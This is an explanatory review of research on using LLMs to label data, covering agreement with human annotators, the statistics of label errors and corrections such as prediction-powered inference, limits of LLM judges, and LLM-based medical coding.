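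Comments about code often assume that the reader knows the code. Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026), in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, used 263 comments in which computer science students explained whether they thought a piece of code was vulnerable to attack. One comment consists of the single word "Address." Four people had divided the comments among themselves and marked each for nine features, such as whether it named a variable or mentioned a possible attack. The researchers then had an LLM do one person's share. With the most detailed prompt, the mean results were:

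| Model | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 0.26 |
| Claude 4 | 74% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-Max | 86% | 0.61 |

Most features were absent from most comments, which inflated the accuracy scores. The human kappa of 0.97 overstates how well two people would agree independently, because it compares each annotator with a reviewer who was checking that annotator's marks. The LLMs labeled the comments without seeing those marks, but their set of comments was easier because the researchers left out those on which the annotator and reviewer had disagreed.

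How the LLMs were given the work may explain part of the failure. Camporese and colleagues uploaded a whole spreadsheet through a chat interface and asked for all nine features at once. They dropped several other models that returned the wrong number of rows. With one of the prompts, GPT-5 marked every comment as naming a variable or method. Spotting a variable name takes little knowledge of security, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max both reached a kappa of 0.79 on that feature.

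Longer prompts helped very little. Adding definitions of the features raised the average kappa from 0.37 to 0.42, adding other annotators' labels lowered it to 0.35, and explaining some difficult cases brought it back to 0.42. The study is a good reason not to label a whole spreadsheet this way, but it is weaker evidence about how well GPT-5 would label one comment when asked one question at a time.

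### Languages and specialist subjects

LLMs have seen far less text in some languages than in others. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, collected 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. Three graduate students sorted the comments into five kinds of hateful content and a "not hateful" group, and a majority vote decided each gold label. The 17 LLMs tested often had F1 scores below 45%.

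The researchers also told each LLM to answer as a person with a particular identity, which should not have affected the label. Switching between "journalist" and "not journalist" changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels on 31% of the comments. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model than several others in the test, changed fewer than 1% of its labels when the identity switched between "female" and "not female". The LLMs often gave reasons that closely resembled the students' even when they chose the wrong label, so a convincing explanation was poor evidence that a label was correct.

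It is hard to tell how much of this failure is due to Bangla, because the study has no matching test in English and its labels overlap. Many violent comments are also offensive, and either could be called harmful. F1 improved as Hasan and colleagues removed labels from the list, most of all when they removed "offensive". They classed none of the 17 models as "human-like", but their standard included an F1 and a kappa of at least 85%, which people in several of the studies above would also have missed. The models were also not recent, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

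German is better covered, and the student-answer study shows that freely available models can sometimes match trained raters in German, even on medical questions. Baumartz and colleagues saw no apparent advantage from two models trained specially on medical or economic text, but this doesn't show that specialist training is useless. Those models had 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Llama 3.3, which most often ranked first, has 70 billion.

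### Results with newer models

Some newer models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) recorded how papers on language technology describe their human annotators. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the gold labels 79.9% of the time, with an alpha of 0.61, and GPT-4.1, an older model, matched them 75.2% of the time. Two people matched each other 79.2% of the time, with an alpha of 0.585. This comparison somewhat favours the LLMs, because the researchers had resolved disagreements in the gold labels but not in the labels they used to compare people.

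Prompt wording can change how often an LLM agrees with a human annotator. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) compared two LLMs with one human annotator on 110 items. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on 84.5% of items when the prompt asked for conservative judgements, and on 92.7% with a less conservative prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement changed less, from 93.6% to 95.5%. Only one person labelled the items, so these rates cannot be compared with agreement between human annotators on the same items.

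Neither study repeats the static-analysis or Bangla tasks, so they can't show whether those failures persist. Newer models still fail on other tasks. GPT-5 did badly on the security comments, though perhaps partly because of the format, and the recent models that Omar and colleagues tested failed AltRA-Test more often than they passed it. A new model that does well on one task still needs to be checked before it is used on another.

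### When people see the LLM's label first

Many projects have a person choose each label but show them the LLM's suggestion. *The LLM Effect* (2024) tested how this affects experts labelling topics in transcripts. The experts' average kappa with the LLM was 0.44 when they worked without suggestions and 0.72 when they could see them. The paper attributes the increase to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

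Some of the experts' changes may have been improvements, since a suggestion can draw attention to a topic the reader missed. Agreement with the LLM doesn't distinguish these improvements from mistakes the experts copied.

The larger experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found a similar shift among crowd workers, but left open whether specialists, or people with ties to the community they were labelling, would resist it better. The results from *The LLM Effect* suggest that expertise alone does not prevent the shift.

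People don't accept every suggestion, however. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of the wrong labels that a model suggested. That study predates LLM annotators, and its model's mistakes may have been easier to spot than an LLM's. Yi shows reviewers two conflicting answers instead of one suggestion and expects this to reduce anchoring, but did not compare the two approaches.

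## What errors in LLM labels do to the model or estimate built on them

Researchers usually collect labels for a further purpose, such as estimating how common hostile posts are, comparing one group of posts with another, or training a classifier. The same 10% error rate can do little harm to one of these results and ruin another, depending on which items the LLM gets wrong.

### Random errors and sample size

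Suppose that an LLM sorts posts into hostile and not hostile, and that every label has the same chance *e* of being wrong, whatever the post contains. If a share *p* of the posts is really hostile, the share that the LLM marks as hostile will be, on average:

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

If an LLM mislabels a share *e* of posts, regardless of their true label or group, the measured gap between two groups is 1 − 2*e* times the real gap. A real gap of 10 percentage points is measured as 8 points with 10% errors and 6 points with 20% errors. The number of posts needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the researcher needs about 1/(1 − 2*e*)<sup>2</sup> times as many posts as with correct labels, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% errors, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. At 50% the labels contain no information, so no number of posts is enough.

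The rule assumes that the LLM mistakes hostile posts for harmless ones as often as the reverse, and that its errors are independent of the group and of one another. It also assumes that roughly half of the posts are hostile. If only about 5% are, the hostile share would vary little without labeling errors, and random errors add a lot of noise to it. With 10% errors, the researcher then needs about four times as many posts, rather than 1.6 times as many.

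Random errors in the labels also dilute the patterns a classifier learns from in the same way. If posts containing the word "liar" are hostile more often than other posts, random errors shrink that difference in the training labels, so the classifier needs more examples to detect it.

### Systematic errors

An LLM that mistakes an affectionate insult for a hostile one will probably do so every time the insult appears. Labelling more posts therefore doesn't reduce the share of these mistakes in the data.

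Even errors that fall at random on individual posts can distort a total. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 posts are hostile and that the LLM has a sensitivity of 90% (it finds 90% of the hostile posts) and a specificity of 90% (it clears 90% of the others):

| | LLM: hostile | LLM: not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really hostile | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Not hostile | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

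The LLM is right about 90% of the posts, but it makes hostility look almost three times as common as it is, at 14%. Only 450 of its 1,400 hostile labels, or 32%, are correct. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give a general formula for this bias:

(1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) − (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence

Here it comes to 0.095 − 0.005, or 9 percentage points. If half the posts were hostile, the two terms would cancel and the same LLM would estimate the share correctly.

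More data makes a wrong estimate look more certain. The usual 95% confidence interval around 14% runs from 11.8% to 16.2% with 1,000 posts and from 13.8% to 14.2% with 100,000, and neither interval contains the true 5%.

A researcher who knows the LLM's error rates can reverse the calculation: (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a more elaborate method of this kind that builds an LLM judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate. The corrected estimate is sensitive to those rates when the label is rare. A researcher who believed the false-positive rate was 12% instead of 10% would get 2.6%, about half the true 5%.

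Comparisons between groups are biased when the LLM makes more mistakes in one group than in the other. Suppose that 20% of the posts are hostile in each of two communities, and that the LLM finds 90% of them in both. If it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless posts in the first community and 15% in the second, where people use more slang, the estimated rates will be 22% and 30%, an eight-point gap caused entirely by the LLM's errors. Camuffo and colleagues cite a proof by Ludwig and colleagues that even an LLM with 95% accuracy can bias an estimate in this way, and that the choice of model or prompt can change the sign of a result.

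In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals from a regression that used them contained the true value only 40% of the time. The researchers also had Flan-UL2, a strong language model for its time, label several hundred items in each of 17 real datasets. Its accuracy was a poor guide to the size of the bias. On misinformation, it was right 77.6% of the time, and its estimate of the share of items containing misinformation was off by 9 percentage points. On emotions, it was right only 70.3% of the time, but its estimates of each emotion's share were off by an average of only 2 points.

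### Prediction-powered inference

A small set of gold labels can remove this bias without anyone having to know where it came from. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method. To estimate a share or an average, it works as follows:

1. Have the LLM label a large number of items, *N*, and take the mean.
2. Draw a separate random sample of *n* items from the same population, and have both people and the LLM label them.
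3. Find the mean difference between the human labels and the LLM's labels in the sample, and add it to the mean from step 1.

In the example, the LLM marks 14% of 10,000 posts as hostile. Suppose it marks 56 of 400 further posts as hostile, while people mark only 20 of the same 400. The mean difference is (20 − 56) ÷ 400, or −9 percentage points, and adding this to 14% gives a corrected estimate of 5%.

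The method is unbiased because the LLM's average error in a random sample matches, on average, its average error in the whole population. This is true however inaccurate the LLM is, but it can fail if the sample is not random, if it comes from different material, or if somebody used the same gold labels to improve the prompt. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) tested the method in simulations and found that it had the intended error rates, whereas an earlier correction method was valid only under very strong assumptions.

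Random sampling leaves some uncertainty. If *Y* is the human label and *f* is the LLM's, the variance of the estimate is:

Var(*f* − *Y*) ÷ *n* + Var(*f*) ÷ *N*

The second term is close to zero when the LLM labels many items, so the precision depends mainly on how much the LLM's errors vary. Human labels alone would give a variance of Var(*Y*) ÷ *n*, so the correction helps only if *f* − *Y* varies less than *Y* does. In the example, it varies more. With 400 human labels, the corrected estimate has a 95% margin of about 3.0 points either way, compared with 2.1 points for the human labels alone, even though the LLM labels 90% of items correctly.

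*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this problem by giving the LLM's labels an adjustable weight, λ. The estimate is the mean of the human labels plus λ times the difference between the mean of the LLM's labels on the large set and their mean on the human-labeled sample. Setting λ to 0 ignores the LLM, and setting it to 1 gives the original method.

The best λ follows from a short calculation. When *N* is very large, the variance is that of *Y* − λ*f*, divided by *n*:

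[Var(*Y*) − 2λ Cov(*Y*, *f*) + λ<sup>2</sup> Var(*f*)] ÷ *n*

This is smallest when λ = Cov(*Y*, *f*) ÷ Var(*f*). It then equals Var(*Y*)(1 − *r*<sup>2</sup>) ÷ *n*, where *r* is the correlation between the human labels and the LLM's. Adding the LLM labels therefore makes *n* human labels as informative as *n* ÷ (1 − *r*<sup>2</sup>) human labels alone. For example, 100 human labels become as informative as 133 if the correlation is 0.5, and as 278 if it is 0.8. Beyond a certain point, having the LLM label more items adds almost nothing, because the limit depends on *n* and *r*, not on the number of LLM labels.

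Although the LLM in the example is 90% accurate, its labels have a correlation of almost exactly 0.5 with the truth because hostile posts are so rare. The best weight for its labels is about 0.3, which reduces the margin of error to 1.9 points. The 400 human labels then give the same precision as about 530 human labels would alone.

### A ceiling on the savings

Dorner and colleagues study how much such corrections can help when an LLM judge grades another model's answers. The gold label is whether an answer is actually right or wrong, and the judge's verdict is a cheap substitute. They prove that no unbiased method can beat the tuned estimate if the gold labels come from a plain random sample and the method uses only the grades. They also show that the squared correlation, *r*<sup>2</sup>, cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it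 is grading. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of gold labels needed for the same precision.

The proof applies to any pair of yes-or-no values, so it also covers labelling rare categories. If 95% of posts are harmless, the same limit applies to any LLM with an accuracy between 50% and 95%. A researcher would need a much more accurate LLM, or a better way of choosing which posts people read, to replace nine-tenths of the human labels on such a task.

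Savings in the experiments were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues found more than a twofold gain only when leading models of 2024 graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot replies, adding GPT-4's verdicts to expert labels never produced a twofold gain. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, and raised the gain to just over twofold when Llama 3.1 405B graded the smaller Llama 3 70B.

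These judges are now old, but the theorem does not depend on which judge is used. The ceiling depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as that model, the ceiling rises from two to eight, so a strong new model may save a lot of work when it grades a weak one. Tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than producing it can also avoid the limit.

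Without any gold labels, an LLM judge can rank the best model last. This can happen when every model correctly answers all the questions the judge can answer, plus some it can't. The judge marks the correct answers to those extra questions as wrong, so the model with the most of them gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues demonstrated this reversal by using GPT-4, which was 84% accurate on MMLU, to judge artificially improved copies of Claude's answers.

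### Regression and the choice of items to check

Many researchers want to estimate more than a single proportion. For example, a political scientist might use a regression to test whether hostile posts come more often from one party's supporters after adjusting for age and region. Prediction-powered inference works for regressions, as do two related methods that give researchers more freedom to choose which items people label.

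*Design-based supervised learning*, from Egami and colleagues, first trains a small model on the gold-labelled items. The model predicts the human label from the LLM's label and anything else known about the item. It never predicts the labels of items it was trained on, because the procedure splits the data into parts and trains a separate model for each. Every item then gets a corrected label:

prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ probability of having been chosen for human labelling

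For items that no person has labelled, the corrected label is just the prediction. Suppose people label a random 1% of posts. If the prediction for one of those posts is 0.3 and a person marks it as hostile, its corrected label is 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 0.01, or 70.3. If the person marks it as harmless, the corrected label is −29.7. These values make no sense as labels for a single post, but corrected labels average out to the truth over many posts, and the researcher can use them in an ordinary regression. The one strict requirement is that the researcher knows each item's chance of selection and that none of these chances is zero.

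Egami and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 bills from the US Congress, using labels from GPT-3. Its confidence intervals and those based on human labels alone both contained the true values about as often as they should have. On a balanced set of bills, where GPT-3 was 68% accurate, the corrected estimates had 14% less error than those from human labels alone. With five worked examples in the prompt, the reduction was 31%. On the misinformation task with 100 gold labels, the typical error fell from 5.0 to 4.3 points. Poor labels did not make the corrected estimates worse, but they improved them little. On a toxicity task where Flan-UL2 did little better than guessing, the typical error fell only from 5.0 to 4.9 points.

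*Confidence-driven inference* directs human labelling to items the LLM is likely to get wrong. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) ask the LLM for a label and then for the probability that the label is right. As human labels come in, a second model learns to predict the LLM's error from its stated confidence. Items with a higher predicted error get a higher chance of human labelling, and the estimate divides each correction by that chance, as in the method above. The method also tunes λ, the weight given to the LLM's labels.

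The procedure resembles routing doubtful items to people, but routing leaves the LLM's confident mistakes in the data. Here every item has some chance of being checked, and the confident mistakes that people find are given more weight to represent the ones that go unchecked. If the LLM's confidence is misleading, the interval is wider but still valid.

Gligorić and colleagues estimated five quantities from online requests, news headlines and news articles, using GPT-4o's labels and about 500 human labels. The second column below shows how often 90% confidence intervals based on GPT-4o's labels alone contained the right value. The other two columns show how much adding GPT-4o's labels increased the effective number of human labels. With a gain of 30%, 500 human labels combined with GPT-4o's give an estimate as precise as 650 human labels alone.

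| Quantity | Correct intervals, LLM only | Gain, items chosen uniformly | Gain, items chosen by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 52% | −17% | 30% |
| Effect of "we" and "us" on politeness | 69% | −8% | 319% |
| Link between words such as "proven" and headlines that take global warming seriously | 0% | 14% | 103% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 2% | 21% | 30% |
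| Share of right-leaning articles | 90% | 61% | 64% |

Of the three kinds of text, GPT-4o agreed with people most closely on the global-warming headlines, with a kappa of 0.57, but its labels alone gave the link the wrong sign. The two largest gains in the last column are more than a doubling, which doesn't contradict the ceiling described above, since that ceiling assumes a plain random sample.

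The advantage over uniform selection comes partly from how the comparison was set up. Gligorić and colleagues treat the uniform method as that of Egami and colleagues, but it uses the LLM's labels at full weight, without the small model that Egami and colleagues train to adjust them. Losses of 17% and 8% are to be expected from an untuned correction with mediocre labels. A fairer test would give both methods the same adjustment and vary only how items are chosen.

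### How often the model or prompt changes the conclusion

Corrections are still uncommon. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on LLM annotation in social science. Of these, 85 recommended LLM annotation, at least under certain conditions, but only four mentioned the risk of false conclusions in the analysis that follows. The paper then measured this risk. The term "hacking" comes from *p*-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result.

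Researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social-science datasets, including tweets, news articles, survey answers and party manifestos. Eighteen LLMs produced 13 million labels for these texts, using five to seven prompts per task. The researchers then wrote 2,361 hypotheses that someone might test with the labels, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with the labels from every combination of model and prompt, and counted how often the conclusions differed at the usual 5% significance level.

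The results for four of the models were:

| Model | False effects | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |

The first column of figures covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover hypotheses where they did. The overall risk gives both groups equal weight. Drawing conclusions at random would give a risk of about 62%. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimate of its size was off by 40% on average.

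By choosing the model and prompt, a researcher could change the conclusion for more than nine hypotheses in ten. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it for 98.1% of hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68.3%. For at least 96% of the hypotheses in each group, at least one combination also gave the right conclusion.

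Those figures overstate the risk for an honest researcher who chooses one sensible model and prompt in advance, for whom the overall risk of 31% is a better guide. Baumann and colleagues tested each hypothesis with at least 90 combinations, some of them using very small models, and 90 attempts will often include a mistake even if each one is usually right. When they kept only the seven strongest models, the share of hypotheses with a possible false effect fell to about 70%, and the share with a possible missed effect fell to about 68%.

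That risk also depends on the benchmark. Results close to the significance threshold flipped most often, and some of those would probably also flip if a second team of people relabelled the texts. The researchers dropped texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which may have made the labelling easier than in a real study. Stronger models had a lower risk, although the improvement slowed with size. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact percentages may not hold for those of late 2026.

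Baumann and colleagues compared LLM labels with human labels, some of which they had flipped at random to reach the same F1 score. On several tasks the LLM labels led to more wrong conclusions than the randomly flipped ones, as one would expect if the LLM's errors were systematic. High F1 scores gave limited protection. In one task, labelling essays for mentions of being a housewife, some combinations had an F1 of 93% and a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. The risk was unrelated to how well human annotators agreed, and an LLM that passed the alternative annotator test could still produce false conclusions.

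Human labels reduced false effects more than better prompts did. With 100 randomly chosen human labels and no LLM, the rate of false effects was about 10%, compared with 30 to 38% for uncorrected LLM labels. A correction such as confidence-driven inference lowered the rate to the intended 5%, but corrected estimates missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often than estimates from uncorrected mixtures of human and LLM labels. With 1,000 human labels and no LLM, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used LLM labels.

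This last result is consistent with the mathematical guarantee that a tuned correction is never less precise than human labels alone, because that guarantee applies to large samples. With a few hundred labels, the method has to estimate λ, the error model and the sampling weights from the same small set, and each estimate adds some noise. Many of the datasets were also so small that 1,000 human labels covered a large part of them, so the LLM labels could add little. A team with a million posts and 1,000 human labels might well gain more from a correction, but the study is a good reason to calculate the human-only estimate as well.

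The easiest precaution is to choose the model, prompt and analysis before seeing any results, and to report every combination tried. A conclusion that holds across several strong models and reworded prompts is less likely to be an artifact of one setup, but it can still be wrong if the models make the same mistake.

### Small models trained on LLM labels

An LLM's labels can also be used to train a smaller, cheaper model, usually called a *student*. The effect of wrong labels on the student depends on the kind of error. In the example of 10,000 posts, two-thirds of the hostile labels are wrong. If the errors are random, 90% of the clearly hostile posts carry the hostile label, compared with 10% of the clearly harmless ones. A student that gives each kind of post its more common label will get both right, and with enough examples it can become more accurate than the LLM. But if the 950 false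 alarms are all sarcastic posts, the student will learn to label sarcasm as hostile, and extra examples will only make it do so more consistently.

Testing the student model on more of the LLM's labels would not reveal the errors it learned from them, because copying those errors would raise its score. The test set therefore needs gold labels, even if the training set has none.

Student models trained on an LLM's labels can be cheap and effective. *JudgeLM* (2023) describes models that learned to grade chatbot answers from 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, which cost about $4,000 in total. The models achieved the best results at the time on two benchmarks. According to *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026), developers now often prefer a fine-tuned judge to prompting a leading model, because the fine-tuned judge is smaller, performs better and is less prone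 to common biases.

These findings suggest that training a judge works better than prompting one, but they don't show whether LLM labels are as good as human labels for training a model. Testing that would require training the same student model twice on the same items, once with each set of labels, and evaluating both versions on fresh gold labels. The comparison should also hold the budget constant, since one expert label may cost as much as hundreds of LLM labels. By the arithmetic above, ten times as many labels would more than make up for random errors of 20%, but not for a consistent misreading of sarcasm.

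A team can also train a small model on human labels, with the LLM's label as one of its inputs. Egami and colleagues tested this approach. With 100 human labels, it reduced the bias on the misinformation task from 9 points to 0.2. On a task about power in conversations, where Flan-UL2's labels were only 61% accurate, it reduced the bias from 26.6 points to 0.2. It did less well in the regression on congressional bills, where its confidence intervals missed the true values too often. The approach is better suited to making good predictions for individual posts than to providing a reliable margin of error.

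## Tasks with hundreds of possible labels or many fields to fill

Most of the tasks described so far ask for one label from a short list, but medical coding uses a list of over 70,000 codes. When a patient leaves a US hospital, a trained coder reads the discharge summary and gives every relevant diagnosis a code from ICD-10-CM, the American version of an international classification of diseases. Other tasks, such as filling in every field of a customer record, involve dozens of questions about the same text, with few options for each.

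### Why long lists of labels cause trouble

An LLM needs a definition of each label, and a long list of definitions may not fit in the prompt. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that all of ICD-10-CM would take more than a million tokens, and the official coding guidelines add 115 pages. Even a list that fits can be too long for the model to use well. When the researchers mixed the right codes for a hospital note with similar wrong ones, F1 fell as the number of wrong codes grew. Adding short descriptions and guidelines to the prompt helped, and the guidelines helped most when there were many codes.

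Long lists also contain more labels that are easy to confuse. Three labels form three pairs, while the 119 narrow task types mentioned earlier form 7,021. Most of those pairs are easy to tell apart, but a codebook has to explain how to distinguish the rest. In ICD-10-CM, for example, the word "sepsis" appears 39 times across several chapters. Code A22.7 covers sepsis caused by anthrax, and T81.44 covers sepsis after a medical procedure.

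Finally, many labels are rare. MIMIC, the collection of hospital records behind most research on medical coding, contains only about a tenth of the codes in ICD-10-CM. A classifier trained on MIMIC has no examples of the other codes to learn from, and researchers can't use MIMIC to measure an LLM's accuracy on them.

### Learning many labels from examples in the prompt

A researcher can put labelled examples in the prompt instead of definitions and let the LLM infer what the labels mean. *LongICLBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six tasks with 28 to 174 labels, using one to five examples per label. For four of the tasks, the table shows the results with five examples per label and the best published score from a specialized model. The scores are percentages, F1 for the two relation tasks and accuracy for the others.

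| Task | Labels | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a bank customer's query (BANKING77) | 77 | 84.4 | 70.4 | 94.4 |
| Relations in news and web text (TacRED) | 41 | 84.2 | 82.3 | 76.8 |
| Relations in TV dialogue (DialogRE) | 36 | 57.7 | 34.3 | 77.1 |
| Word or phrase linking two sentences (Discovery) | 174 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 87.4 |

On Discovery, GPT-4 Turbo did no better than guessing, which would be right 0.6% of the time. But the number of labels doesn't explain all of these results. BANKING77 has twice as many labels as DialogRE but was easier, probably in part because its examples are short queries rather than stretches of dialogue. The comparison on Discovery is also uneven, because that dataset has at least 10,000 training examples of each label and the LLMs saw at most five.

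Gemini's accuracy on Discovery was 14% with one example per label. Adding examples sometimes lowered accuracy, and Claude 3 Opus fell from 60% to 26% on BANKING77 as the examples increased from one to five per label. Grouping examples of the same label together also lowered the scores of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini on TacRED by more than 20%, so the examples are worth shuffling.

Later in 2024, *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* found that most models struggled to use examples once the prompt exceeded 32,000 tokens. Researchers still use tasks of this kind to test long prompts. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) includes BANKING77, and *Learning how to Forget* (2026) has tasks with up to 151 labels. The LongICLBench scores come from 2024 models, so they are poor evidence of how a current model would do on Discovery.

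### How many human labels match the automatic ones

*Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) measured how many human labels a team must collect before cheap automatic labels stop being useful. The automatic labels came from *weak supervision*, in which people write simple rules, such as keywords that suggest a particular kind of bank query, and a majority vote settles conflicts between the rules. BANKING77 had 209 of these rules. The researchers trained one classifier on human labels alone and another on the rules' labels followed by the same human labels, then looked for the number of human labels at which the first classifier caught up with the second.

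On BANKING77, and on Amazon reviews from 31 product categories, this took more than 1,000 human labels, compared with fewer than 200 on four of six older tasks, which had far fewer classes. A higher total is to be expected, since 1,000 labels spread over 77 classes is only 13 per class. Uneven classes also matter. In a set of contract terms where over 90% of the sentences belong to one class, the classifier trained only on human labels was still about 5 points behind after using all 200 available labels.

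The second classifier used the human labels as well as the rules, so these results don't show that the rules replaced 1,000 human labels. Writing the rules for each of the two larger tasks also took about 250 labelled examples. The study suggests that even crude automatic labels can be a good starting point when there are many classes, though it did not test labels from a prompted LLM.

### Medical coding from memory

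*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LLMs could produce a medical code from its official description. The test covered every code that had appeared in a year of records at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. The table shows how often each model returned exactly the right code in December 2023.

| Model | ICD-9-CM (7,697 older diagnosis codes) | ICD-10-CM (15,950 diagnosis codes) | CPT (3,673 procedure codes) |
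|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.9% | 33.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.9% | 18.2% | 31.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 10.7% | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

Some of the wrong answers were codes that don't exist, and others were too vague for billing. The models did much better on common codes. In a sample weighted towards codes the hospitals used often, GPT-4 gave the right code or an equivalent one about 80% of the time.

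This tested the LLMs' memory, whereas human coders look codes up. It also didn't require them to find the diagnoses in a patient's notes, and Mount Sinai warned at the time that LLMs might do even worse on real cases.

### Making a shortlist

An LLM doesn't have to remember 70,000 codes if a search program can find the plausible ones. The procedure is:

1. Pick out the phrases in the text that may need a label.
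2. Convert each phrase and each label's description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. For each phrase, take the closest labels, perhaps ten of them.
4. Give the LLM the text and the full definitions of those labels, and ask it to choose one or to answer that none fits.

The LLM can't choose a label that the search missed. If the right label is on the shortlist 90% of the time, and the LLM then picks it 90% of the time, overall accuracy is 81%. Measuring the two steps separately is useful because a longer shortlist is more likely to include the right label but makes it harder for the LLM to pick it.

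*Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) used this method to assign primary-care codes to 437 short clinical phrases in Brazilian Portuguese. A search program found candidates among 73,563 labelled concepts, and 33 LLMs chose from them. Twenty-eight of the LLMs had an F1 above 0.8. Coding a short phrase is much easier than finding every diagnosis in a long discharge summary, but the result shows that a lookup can remove much of the 2024 failure. In September 2025, researchers from the group behind the 2024 study also reported that a lookup step made LLMs more accurate, in some cases more accurate than physicians (Mount Sinai, *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes*).

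### Choosing level by level

If the labels form a hierarchy, the LLM can choose a broad group first, then choose among only the options in that group, and so on down to the narrowest level. With 119 task types in 26 groups, it would choose among 26 options and then among four or five on average. Each prompt is short, but choosing the wrong group early on rules out the right label. If the LLM is 95% accurate at each of three levels, it is 86% accurate overall. Following the best two or three options at each level reduces this risk but requires more calls.

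This works badly when similar labels sit in distant branches, as the sepsis codes do. Human coders therefore start from an alphabetical index of medical terms, then use the hierarchy to check that they have the most specific code. Motzfeldt and colleagues built a system that does the same. An LLM extracts phrases from the notes, selects matching terms from the index, checks the resulting codes against the hierarchy and guidelines, and removes codes that conflict.

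The comparison model was PLM-ICD, a much smaller language model trained on past records. It computes a separate score for every code. In the table, micro-F1 pools all the code assignments, so common codes affect it more than they affect macro-F1.

| System | Codes to choose from | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Llama 70B with every code in the prompt | 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
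| Four-step system with the same Llama 70B | 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Four-step system with Qwen3 235B | 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Four-step system with Llama 70B | 70,000 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Dividing the work into steps raised the same model's micro-F1 from 0.28 to 0.38. PLM-ICD still did better on common codes, partly because it was trained on records from the same hospital. The strongest version of the four-step system had 62% of the right codes among its candidates after the first step, but only 47% by the end. Both this version and PLM-ICD got the exact set of codes right for at most about 2% of patients.

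### Fixed steps, free search and trained classifiers

Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, ran the four-step system with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. They also built an *agent*, an LLM that decides what to look up next, and gave it nine tools for searching the code index, tables and guidelines. The agent could submit only codes it had found in a search, so it could not invent any. The table shows micro-F1 on 150 discharge summaries, and on 153 with codes for injuries and their causes. A code is rare if it appeared at most 100 times in PLM-ICD's training data, and common if it appeared more than 1,000 times.

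| System | All: rare | All: common | Injuries: rare | Injuries: common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Four fixed steps | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Agent with tools | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Same LLM without tools | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

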